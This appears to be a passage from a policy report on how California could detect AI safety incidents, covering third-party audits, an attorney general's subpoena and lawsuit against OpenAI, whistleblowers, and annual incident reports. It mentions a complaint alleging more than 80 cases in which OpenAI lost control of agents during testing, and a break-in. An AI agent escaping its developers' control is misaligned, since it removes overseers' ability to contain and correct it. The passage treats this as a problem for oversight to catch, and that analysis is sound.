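Outside audits are better suited to unseen capabilities, because auditors can run tests that the company never considered. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual third-party audits. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. But an audit starting on a random day of the year would have had only about a 13% chance of starting in the 46 days between the team's observation and the break-in. Permanent on-site auditors avoid this problem, though they still depend on the company to show them the right records.

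Inspectors with legal powers can demand records that a company would rather keep private. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that it has been open about the problem and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The gap does not prove suppression, because the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

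This investigation began after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in. Without a public incident, inspectors may not know which company to visit or which records to request. A whistleblower can help even with incomplete knowledge. An inspector would know where to start if an employee could say only that a team saw something odd in late May and that its messages are still on the server.

Congress is also considering stronger rules. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add provisions on containing models to a separate federal bill.

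From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an anonymised annual report on disclosures from covered employees, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. These will be the first official figures on how insiders and companies use the reporting system. If they show many incidents and few disclosures, companies may be reporting dangers before employees feel they have to. If both numbers are close to zero, it will be hard to tell whether little went wrong, the reporting thresholds were too high or nobody noticed the problems.
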